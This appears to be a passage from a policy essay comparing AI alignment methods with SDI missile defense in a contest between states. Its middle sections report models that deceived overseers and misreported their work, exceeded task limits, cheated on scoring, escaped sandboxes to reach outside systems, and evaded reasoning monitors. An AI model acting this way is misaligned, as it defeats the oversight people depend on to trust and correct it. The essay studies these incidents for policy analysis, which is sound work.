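OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It took a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year and fine-tuned it with nearly the same RLHF procedure as InstructGPT, using conversations instead of single requests. Reuters reported a UBS estimate that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. UBS's analysts could not recall a faster rise in twenty years of following the internet.

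People soon disagreed about how much of this was due to alignment. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, argued in early 2023 that the method still mattered little to revenue. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder tricks could fix the most obvious problems. He also expected that companies would have adopted RLHF whatever safety researchers did. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who wanted to make useful things, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Christiano thought ChatGPT caused a stir because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and that people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

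One commenter replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a good deal between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Their estimates were closer than their rhetoric suggested. The commenter put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money would go more directly toward AGI. Neither had much evidence for these figures.

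Later in 2023, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argued that practical alignment work speeds up AI a great deal. He thought AI would still be a minor news item if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after it posted racist messages. He compared alignment to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. In one respect this is a better nuclear analogy than missile defense, because a bomb's controls, like alignment, protect owners from their own weapon.

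### Checking the claims against later events

Christiano's claim about imitation has held up fairly well for helpfulness. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. In 65 percent of comparisons, people judged its answers equal to or better than those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The two had different base models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF, but it shows how far demonstrations alone can go.

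Preventing bad answers is a different matter, and may count for more when a company decides whether to release a product. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some of its users. Some of Christiano's critics took this as evidence for their side because they guessed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and relied on imitation. Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, so a stronger model than ChatGPT's had behaved worse. Microsoft kept the service running but limited conversations to five turns for a while, so poor alignment reduced the use of a capable system without ending it.

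The evidence on adoption favors Christiano. Google's DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT appeared, and Anthropic had published its own RLHF results months before that. By 2024, Meta was replacing the reinforcement learning step with direct preference optimization, a simpler method that trains the model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Companies could therefore replace RLHF in the narrow sense, though Meta's substitute still relied on human preferences.

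Nielsen's point about Tay was probably right for 2022 and seems less true now. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. Six days later, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. By then buyers knew chatbots were useful, and an embarrassing failure no longer made them doubt the whole technology.

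RLHF, or something close to it, was thus probably necessary for a large company to offer a chatbot to the general public in 2022, and someone would probably have released such a chatbot within a year or so anyway. The benefit also reached China, where Alibaba described its own RLHF-trained chat models in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. A rival government had reason to worry that RLHF would speed up AI everywhere, but little reason to think it would give the United States a lasting lead.

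### GPT-6.1 Astra

If alignment makes capable systems usable, poor alignment should leave some of them unused. The clearest example is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Less than four weeks earlier, on September 3, Campbell (2026) had reported the company's claim that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was "the most intelligent and aligned model" in *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*.

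OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also exceeded the limits of its tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model would continue without asking permission and might use outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

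The same model had become better at finishing tasks. OpenAI had been trying to reduce what it calls "model laziness," in which a model stops before a hard task is done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but working around obstacles also leads it to exceed its limits. Developers would not have had to choose between persistence and restraint if they could have trained for both, so this is good evidence that an alignment advance can make existing capability usable.

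However, poor alignment did not keep the capability unused for long. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer for a new Astra. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept working on other models in the family. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26, covers GPT-6.1 Terra and includes tests of whether Terra respects warnings and avoids deceiving users.

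GPT-6.2 Astra does not seem to have been much better aligned than the model customers already had. Its system card, the safety document released with it, is quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller model Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception." It resembles one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The standard for release may therefore have been rough parity with the previous model, which is easier to meet than a fixed standard would be.

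Alignment is a condition of use only to the extent that a developer or its customers insist on it, and other companies apply different standards. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests by Gray Swan, a startup that measures how often models cheat by exploiting gaps in the way a task is scored. Over 25 scenarios, the cheating rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating on a test is a different fault from exceeding one's authority, and Gray Swan's scenarios may not resemble ordinary use. Still, Google had been offering Gemini 3.8 Flash since September.

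### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also held back some training and testing that year, mostly after their models had broken out of test environments. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests, and wrote on August 31 that it had interrupted some of its work.

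Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the next incident happened on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to be offline during training got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

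| Company | What it paused | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models due for release | July's break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks, by OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning environments | Breaches of three organizations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | The agent that got online on September 20 | At most 11 days |

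Better containment was mainly what allowed OpenAI to resume training on October 1. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company cut off internet access, set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their environments, and fixed the flaws they found. None of these steps required the models to have better intentions. A state that fears its own AI could likewise go ahead without an alignment breakthrough by containing the AI more securely, at least while the containment holds.

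METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had found an exploit in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

Pauses this short may not set a developer back much. *GPT-6 Astra*, a skeptical commentary on that model's system card, argues that if a few days' training is enough to get a generation ahead, stopping for a while will not mean much. But the pauses do show that a company with a great deal of money at stake will stop for fear of its own models, which matters for the lost-restraint side of the argument. That fear lasted only until engineers had repaired the particular hole.

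### Safety rules as conditions of release

OpenAI also has a written rule, the Preparedness Framework, whose April 2025 version makes release depend on safeguards.

1. OpenAI tests a model in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
2. If the model reaches the "High" threshold in any of them, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently.
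3. If the model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards during development as well.

Under such a rule, better safeguards can let a company release a model it would otherwise have withheld, even if the model's capabilities haven't changed. Alignment is one of these safeguards, along with monitoring, limits on access and protection against theft. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra had become its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

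OpenAI's rule on AI self-improvement is the most relevant to rivalry between states. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released that meets the rule's High threshold, which OpenAI compares in its framework to giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, which is close to the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and Khoja treat as the clearest trigger for sabotage. The rule bars OpenAI from developing such a system without sufficient safeguards. If the company followed the rule, an alignment breakthrough might allow it to cross the line that MAIM's supporters want states to enforce.

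The rule may not hold, though. The same version of the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead.

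These changes weaken the analogy with missile defense. The more willing companies are to go ahead without adequate safeguards when a competitor is close behind, the less restraint an alignment breakthrough can remove. The Soviet deterrent, by contrast, did not weaken when the United States was in a hurry. Anthropic paused some of its work in August, six months after it had dropped the pledge, so an alarming incident did more to restrain it that summer than a written promise did.

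### Military and state use

Governments that adapt models built for the public show who chooses the goals of an aligned system. Meta's license for its Llama models barred military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American defense agencies and contractors. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, announced Defense Llama the same month. It had trained a Llama 3 model further on military doctrine and the law of armed conflict, for work such as planning operations and studying an adversary's vulnerabilities.

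In June 2025, Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for American national security agencies and listed fewer refusals when working with classified material among their advantages. Anthropic had taught its public models when to refuse, and it changed that behavior for a customer it trusted. OpenAI does something similar for cybersecurity. It planned to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals only to a small group it had approved separately. Refusals that a developer can adjust for each customer don't reassure anyone that customer might attack.

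A developer does not always decide how its models are used. In February 2026, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued the government. A rival state would learn from this that one company's limits bind the American military only until it finds another supplier. Gorbachev had made much the same complaint about Reagan's assurances, which could not bind a later president.

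In a June 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described a model called ChatBIT. They had trained an early version of Meta's Llama, with 13 billion parameters, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer questions and help with intelligence work. They hoped to use it later for planning, training simulations and command decisions. Reuters, which brought the paper to wide attention that November, could not establish whether the army had put the model into service. Meta said the use was unauthorized, but the company could not prevent such use once the parameters were public.

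ChatBIT is good evidence that a military can give an open model different goals, but weaker evidence that the Chinese army gained anything from alignment training. Its dataset of 100,000 records was small, and the researchers did the instruction training themselves. They claimed that ChatBIT performed about 90 percent as well as GPT-4 but did not clearly explain how they measured this.

The Chinese government has also made a kind of alignment a legal condition of civilian use. The *Interim Measures* for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. In early 2024, a national standards committee issued a technical document that set numerical thresholds for these requirements. A model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more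 than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. These refusal rates are measures of harmlessness and helpfulness much like the ones Anthropic's researchers used, except that the state decides what counts as harm.

American and Chinese developers use largely the same methods to make models obey, and the methods work for either side's aims. A laser satellite could also have served either side, but few countries could have built one, whereas some models trained with these methods can be downloaded.

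### What uncontrolled cases can establish

OpenAI released no version of ChatGPT without RLHF, so there is no direct comparison to show how much RLHF contributed to its success. ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in its underlying model, training, chat interface and price (it was free), and each of these might account for some of its success. The same problem affects newer models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, credits years of research and heavy investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. OpenAI changed the model, its monitoring, its containment and some of its access rules between shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell which change made the release possible.

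Companies also supply most of the evidence about themselves, and they have reasons to present it favorably. Announcing that a model is too poorly behaved to release costs a company some revenue, but it also suggests that the company is careful and its technology is powerful. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public. These incentives do not make their accounts false. Shelving a flagship model just before a developer conference is an expensive way to get publicity, and OpenAI reported several things in the GPT-6.2 card that reflected badly on the company.

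OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz infers that alignment tests will become more misleading over time, so similar scores may hide a decline in alignment. If he is right, a company could faithfully follow its release rules and still release a badly aligned model.

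The record is also incomplete, because it covers only the models that companies announced and the incidents they chose to disclose or could not hide. A government that kept a powerful system in a laboratory because it did not trust the system would have no reason to tell anyone. Its rivals might first learn that it had solved the problem when it put the system into use.

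## What models of deterrence and arms races imply for tools that both protect and empower

A government that cannot see into a rival's laboratories has to guess what the alignment research there will lead to. Governments have faced the same problem with weapons, and the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the standard account of it in 1978. He started from the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself usually makes its neighbors less safe, so they arm too, even if no one wants a war.

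### Telling defense from offense

Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether the weapons that protect a state also let it attack. If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying only defensive ones. Its neighbors get a warning if it starts buying offensive weapons, and governments can agree to ban weapons mainly useful for attack. Jervis wrote that a clear difference comes close to abolishing the dilemma. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier and nobody can tell the weapons apart.

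Many weapons are useful for both attack and defense. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles that covered the battlefield, even though such missiles have to wait for the enemy's planes. Jervis therefore asked only whether a weapon helps more in attack or in defense. A fort is almost purely defensive because it cannot move. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to put guns only at the back of merchant ships, so that they could not be used to start a fight.

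Refusal training is the closest alignment method to Wilson's guns, because it removes a use from a model and adds none. RLHF for helpfulness is more like a tank, which can serve a defender or an attacker. All the benefits Jervis described require outsiders to be able to see such a difference. A foreign government could photograph a fort or a ship's guns, but training that adds refusals and training that adds obedience run on the same computers, with the same staff and much of the same code.

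He also noticed that nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels of offensive and defensive. When neither side can protect its cities, missiles aimed at cities are defensive because a state would fire them only in retaliation, while a shield over cities is offensive because its owner could attack and escape the consequences. Some arms controllers therefore opposed defenses around cities but favored them around missile silos, where they protect the ability to retaliate.

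Alignment could resemble either kind of shield. If a government already uses AI to sort intelligence reports and will keep doing so, making that system more reliable prevents accidents and does little to reduce a rival's security, much like a silo defense. A method that made the government willing to build a superintelligence it had feared building would be more like a shield over cities. Which kind a method resembles depends on whether it still works on far more capable systems, and neither side could learn that from reading about it.

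### Inspecting a dual-use technology

States sometimes solve this kind of problem by letting each other's inspectors in. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies when they do so for technologies with both civilian and military uses. It scores 24 weapons technologies on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration, which is how widely a technology has spread through a country's armed forces and economy. Inspectors have to look closely when distinguishability is poor, and close inspection exposes many unrelated secrets when integration is high.

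| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone." Their best example is anti-satellite weapons. Attacking satellites was also the most likely use of SDI components as weapons. The superpowers tried and failed to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Soviets wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984,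 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much.

Civilian and military uses are harder to distinguish for alignment methods than for satellites. The methods have no physical form to observe, civilian and military developers use the same procedures, and a developer can convert a model from one purpose to another with new instructions or a little more training. The methods are also highly integrated into civilian products, since nearly every commercial chatbot depends on them. To learn the purpose of a training run, an inspector would need to see the data, the reward model and perhaps the parameters, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

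However, Vaynman and Volpe left components and supporting technologies out of their data, because states seldom gain much from limiting them. Alignment methods would probably fall into that group, so their findings apply better to AI systems than to the methods used to train them. A ban on alignment research is unlikely, since nearly everyone wants more of it. The more relevant problem is that a state doing purely protective work would have no good way to prove it.

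Vaynman and Volpe suggest a remedy in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. A cartel of leading states and companies would enforce standards, such as watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols, that make military AI look different from civilian AI. This amounts to requiring Wilson's guns by agreement. But a safety protocol would be a poor marker as long as developers can adjust refusals for each customer and outsiders cannot check which version an army uses.

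### Control and misuse

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many alignment methods add a great deal to the harm a state could do. Their argument is about AGI, which they define as AI that does virtually all intellectual work much better than people. If the methods added little to that harm, outsiders would have less need to tell them apart.

1. An AGI with the wrong goals might take power from humanity, so leaving it misaligned is dangerous.
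2. A person who wanted to dominate others with an AGI would have to carry out plans through it. If it did not reliably pursue that person's goals, such plans would be extremely hard to carry out and perhaps impossible.
3. Alignment techniques make AI systems predictable and useful, and many of them give fine control over behavior.
4. Techniques that work therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover and increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

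The argument depends mostly on the second step. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that partial alignment might be enough for a single catastrophic act, which would make misuse possible well before anyone had solved alignment. If so, a further advance would add less to the danger than the argument suggests. They support the third step by noting that Anthropic's researchers said Constitutional AI makes it easier to train pernicious systems. InstructGPT's greater toxicity when asked to be toxic was a small example of this.

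The risk also depends on what access people have to the model. Anyone who can chat with a model can try to jailbreak it, but RLHF requires permission to train it further, and editing its internal activity requires access to its parameters. Developers have all of this access, and so does a government that can coerce them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection against people who can retrain it, and they are the people who matter most in a contest between states.

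Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the result a tradeoff that depends on circumstances, and they allow several exceptions.

- **Inclusive alignment.** If a system serves everyone whose interests count, nobody is left outside for it to harm. In practice, whoever holds the parameters could retrain it.
- **Partial alignment.** A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out a long hostile plan.
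- **Static alignment.** A system might match its owner's goals today without following them when they change. This makes long plans harder, though the system may become misaligned as the owner's goals drift.
- **Limited goals or planning.** A system may have goals with a definite end, or act on learned rules of thumb instead of plans.
- **Robustness research.** This work keeps a system's behavior stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Because it does not aim to give the system new goals, it may have no direct path to misuse.

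Static alignment deserves more attention from people who worry about rival states. A system with a fixed refusal to attack other countries might give a rival the lasting assurance that Gorbachev could not get from Reagan. IAPS describes a similar idea, in which the United States could write into the rules for its models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a new AI without that rule. IAPS doubts that Washington would accept this limit. Many safety researchers would object too, because they want systems to be corrigible (open to correction by people), and this system would resist correction by design. Rivals would also need to confirm that the rule was in place.

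Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe their conclusion as speculative because it rests on a few techniques in a fast-changing field, though it is plausible for those techniques. It shows that a rival would have reason to fear a successful alignment method, but not how the rival would respond.

### When safety speeds up a race

People who want their country to race to AGI often think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with payoffs of 3 for each state if neither races and 2 for each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do.

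Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because it leaves out catastrophic risks that racing increases. They list takeover by a misaligned AGI, misuse of an aligned one, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to systems that each do what they are told. An alignment breakthrough would greatly reduce only the risk of takeover, and it might make misuse and preventive war more likely. Even so, a government that had thought mainly about takeover would find racing more attractive after such a breakthrough.

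In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on precautions. They found that the danger can increase with more teams, more enmity between teams, and better information about one another's capabilities. The last finding is a problem for proposals that rely on monitoring. Their model does not cover how teams would respond if someone found a way to be safe that slowed them down less, though a formal model could.

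A smaller model, with invented numbers, can address that question. Two states each choose a speed, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total speed. The winner then deploys its AI. The chance of a disaster is the winner's speed multiplied by k, the danger that each unit of speed adds. Losing to a rival whose AI works safely counts as 0, winning safely is worth V = 10, and a disaster costs both states D = 35. Each state picks the speed that gives it the best expected result given the other's speed. If the two are alike, then

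chance of disaster = V / (3V + 2D) = 10 / (30 + 70) = 10%

The chance of disaster does not depend on the danger factor k. If a new alignment method halves k, both states double their speed and the chance stays at 10 percent, an effect economists call risk compensation.

| Situation | Speeds | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough, k = 0.02 | 5 and 5 | 10% |
| Both states have the method, k = 0.01 | 10 and 10 | 10% |
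| Only one state has the method | 8.6 and 5.5 | 9.5% |
| Both have it, and it doubles the value of winning | 15.4 and 15.4 | 15.4% |
| Both have it, but neither can go faster than 8 | 8 and 8 | 8% |

If only one state has the method, it wins 61 percent of the time, and the other state becomes more reckless to keep up. The other state's expected result falls from 1 to about 0.1, even though the method only makes its owner's AI safer. So purely protective alignment can leave a rival much worse off. If the method also makes the winner more powerful, as the fourth case assumes, the chance of disaster rises by about half, and both states end up less safe than before the discovery.

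These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The model treats danger as proportional to speed, gives the whole prize to one winner, and assumes each state knows the other's position. Except in the last case, it also sets no limit on speed, whereas real developers run short of chips and electricity. Where these shortages limit their speed more than fear of disaster does, better safety makes disaster less likely. The model also leaves out sabotage, which a losing state might prefer to racing recklessly.

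### What a rival could observe

Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival approaching dominance sabotages the rival's project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the state may not notice the rival's progress. Spies and satellites can track chips, computing power and data centers, but a decisive advance might come from a new algorithm, model design or way of learning from data. The article cites R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. A state could also see a threat that isn't there. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, for example, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

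An alignment breakthrough would be among the hardest advances for a rival to detect. RLHF and the fixes found by Anthropic's automated researchers used little computing power or data, and work on that scale would not show up in photographs of a data center. The rival would have to rely on public claims, stolen documents, or the sudden release of a system its owner had held back. Spying to check a laboratory's progress also looks much like spying to steal the method, so closer observation might raise tensions.

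MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, compares the proposal with seven conditions for successful deterrence. Two matter most here. The forbidden action must require crossing a red line, and the other side must be able to monitor that line. Developers cannot predict how good their own next model will be at finding software flaws, so a foreign government has little chance of doing so. A state can also approach a red line in steps too small to justify an attack. Alignment research makes this problem worse because it gives no sign of when a system becomes trustworthy enough to use.

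Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that a threat can deter even when nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold. But vagueness can also make a state fear that harmless work will provoke an attack, which gives it less reason to do even protective research openly.

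The clearest trigger for an attack under MAIM, fully automated AI research, has no direct connection with alignment. A rival that attacked whenever it saw thousands of AI agents improving AI would attack whether or not it thought the agents were under control. Under that version of MAIM, an alignment breakthrough matters only if it makes a state willing to start automated research, or leads a rival to expect that the state will start it.

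A rival that saw the danger also might not act on it. IAPS breaks MAIM into three premises. It gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China will then delay the American program by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three premises hold. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, but they show how an argument can be unlikely overall even when each step is likely.

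### A toy example of sabotage

Suppose one state announces that it can reliably control very powerful AI, and its rival must decide whether to sabotage the project. The numbers here are invented. The rival loses 20 by attempting sabotage, which succeeds half the time. If the claim is true and the project survives, the rival loses 100 because of the controlled AI. The rival assigns probability p to the claim being true.

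In the first case, the alignment method adds no power of its own, so a false claim does not harm the rival. Sabotage then prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 100 × p. If p is above 40 percent, this is more than the 20 the rival loses by carrying out the sabotage.

Now suppose the rival loses 30 even if the claim is false, because the method makes ordinary AI systems more useful. The expected loss without sabotage is 100p + 30(1 − p), or 30 + 70p. Sabotage is worthwhile if half of that exceeds 20, so the threshold falls to about 14 percent. A rival that thinks the claim is probably false now has a reason to attack, mostly to stop the method's everyday benefits.

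Much of that loss of 30 might have happened without the method. If ordinary research would have caused 25 anyway, sabotage can prevent only 5 when the claim is false. The expected preventable loss is then 5 + 95p, and the threshold returns to about 37 percent. The method's added power therefore gives a rival little extra reason to attack if the state would soon have gained that power by other means.

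This last step counts the 100 as harm on top of what ordinary research would do. If the 100 already includes the 25, sabotage can prevent only 75 when the claim is true, and the threshold rises to 50 percent. Even then, the method's own power makes only a small difference, because the threshold would be 53 percent without it.

| Version | Preventable loss if the claim is true | Preventable loss if it is false | Threshold if sabotage works half the time | Threshold if it works a quarter of the time |
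|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added power | 100 | 0 | 40% | 80% |
| Method costs the rival 30 regardless | 100 | 30 | 14% | 71% |
| Ordinary research would impose 25 of the 30 | 100 | 5 | 37% | 79% |
| The same, with 25 also taken off the 100 | 75 | 5 | 50% | Never pays |

The last column matters because assuming that sabotage works half the time may be too optimistic. *Refining MAIM* argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it, since developers can return to a saved copy of a model and spread their computers over many sites. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those within its reach. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often covertly sabotage each other's AI projects, and both projects continue more slowly. If sabotage works only a quarter of the time, even a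 rival facing the full added power of 30 has to be fairly confident that the claim is true for sabotage to be worthwhile.

The example assumes that a state whose alignment claim is false does not build the powerful system. If it builds the system anyway and loses control, the rival may lose as much as it would from a controlled one. Suppose that loss is also 100. If the rival thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that the other state would build the system without working alignment, sabotage is the better choice even if the rival is certain that the claim is false. In that case, the motive for sabotage exists even without an honest alignment breakthrough.

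The figure of 100 is also doubtful. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, the real loss may be much smaller. With no added power and a loss of 40 or less, sabotage would never be worthwhile. But Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a government that wrongly expects to lose 100 will act as if that figure were correct.

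The example assumes that an attacker loses 20, but retaliation for a real attack might be far more damaging. The rival could also wait for better evidence, and a state that expected sabotage could hide its breakthrough, or claim a false one to attract investors. A frightened government might attack well below the thresholds in the table, and a cautious one might not attack even at the highest.

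## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

At Reykjavik, Reagan told Gorbachev he thought the Soviets had two worries about SDI. The United States might use its defenses to attack the Soviet Union, or it might strike first and rely on them to stop the retaliation. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), the American record of the afternoon of October 11, he answered the first worry with an assurance and the second with a proposal to eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles. The two worries nearly match the distinction between added power and lost restraint. The table compares SDI with alignment mainly on added power.

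| Feature | SDI | Alignment methods | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component does both jobs | Yes against satellites, seldom against the ground | Yes for obedience, no for refusals | Mostly |
| The second use survives if the protection fails | Yes | Yes, until the system is dangerous to its owner | Partly |
| What the second use does to a rival | Destroys its satellites | Makes the owner stronger in general | No |
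| Warning for a rival | Years | Weeks or months | No |
| Deployment is visible | Mostly | Hardly | No |
| Something else does the second job better | Nuclear weapons, against the ground | Ordinary capability research, except for obedience | Mostly |
| A rival can copy it | Slowly and at great cost | Within about a year, for RLHF | No |

### One component, two jobs

A useful test is whether an owner could keep the protection and give up the second use. The United States could have kept its missile defense and given up the ability to attack ground targets by choosing a laser whose light the air absorbs. Reagan told Gorbachev that he would work with the Soviets on any remaining concerns about such attacks, and a limit on wavelengths would have been a practical way to address them. The limit would not have protected satellites, since there is no air between them and the laser.

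Alignment methods divide in a similar way. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests without making it more useful, although whoever holds the parameters can undo that training. Nobody can separate the two uses of obedience, because a system that reliably pursues its owner's goals is safe for the owner for the same reason that it is dangerous to the owner's enemies. Obedience therefore corresponds to the laser's effect on satellites, which no design change could have made harmless.

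### When the protection fails

Nikolai Basov, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, led the failed Terra-3 program. He said afterward that it had at least made sure that "nobody can shoot down a ballistic missile by a laser beam," as SDI's first chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, recalls in *Sword of Heat*. The Soviets went on developing anti-satellite lasers. Similarly, RLHF cannot guarantee control of a system more capable than its overseers, but it makes ordinary chatbots useful.

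The comparison fails for very powerful AI systems. If the missile shield had failed, its owner could still have controlled the leftover anti-satellite lasers, but if alignment fails, the developer might not be able to control a powerful AI. OpenAI saw a mild form of this problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, whose persistence also led it to exceed the limits set for it. A failure of alignment also would not reassure a rival, whereas the failure of the American shield would have reassured Moscow.

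### Direct harm and general power

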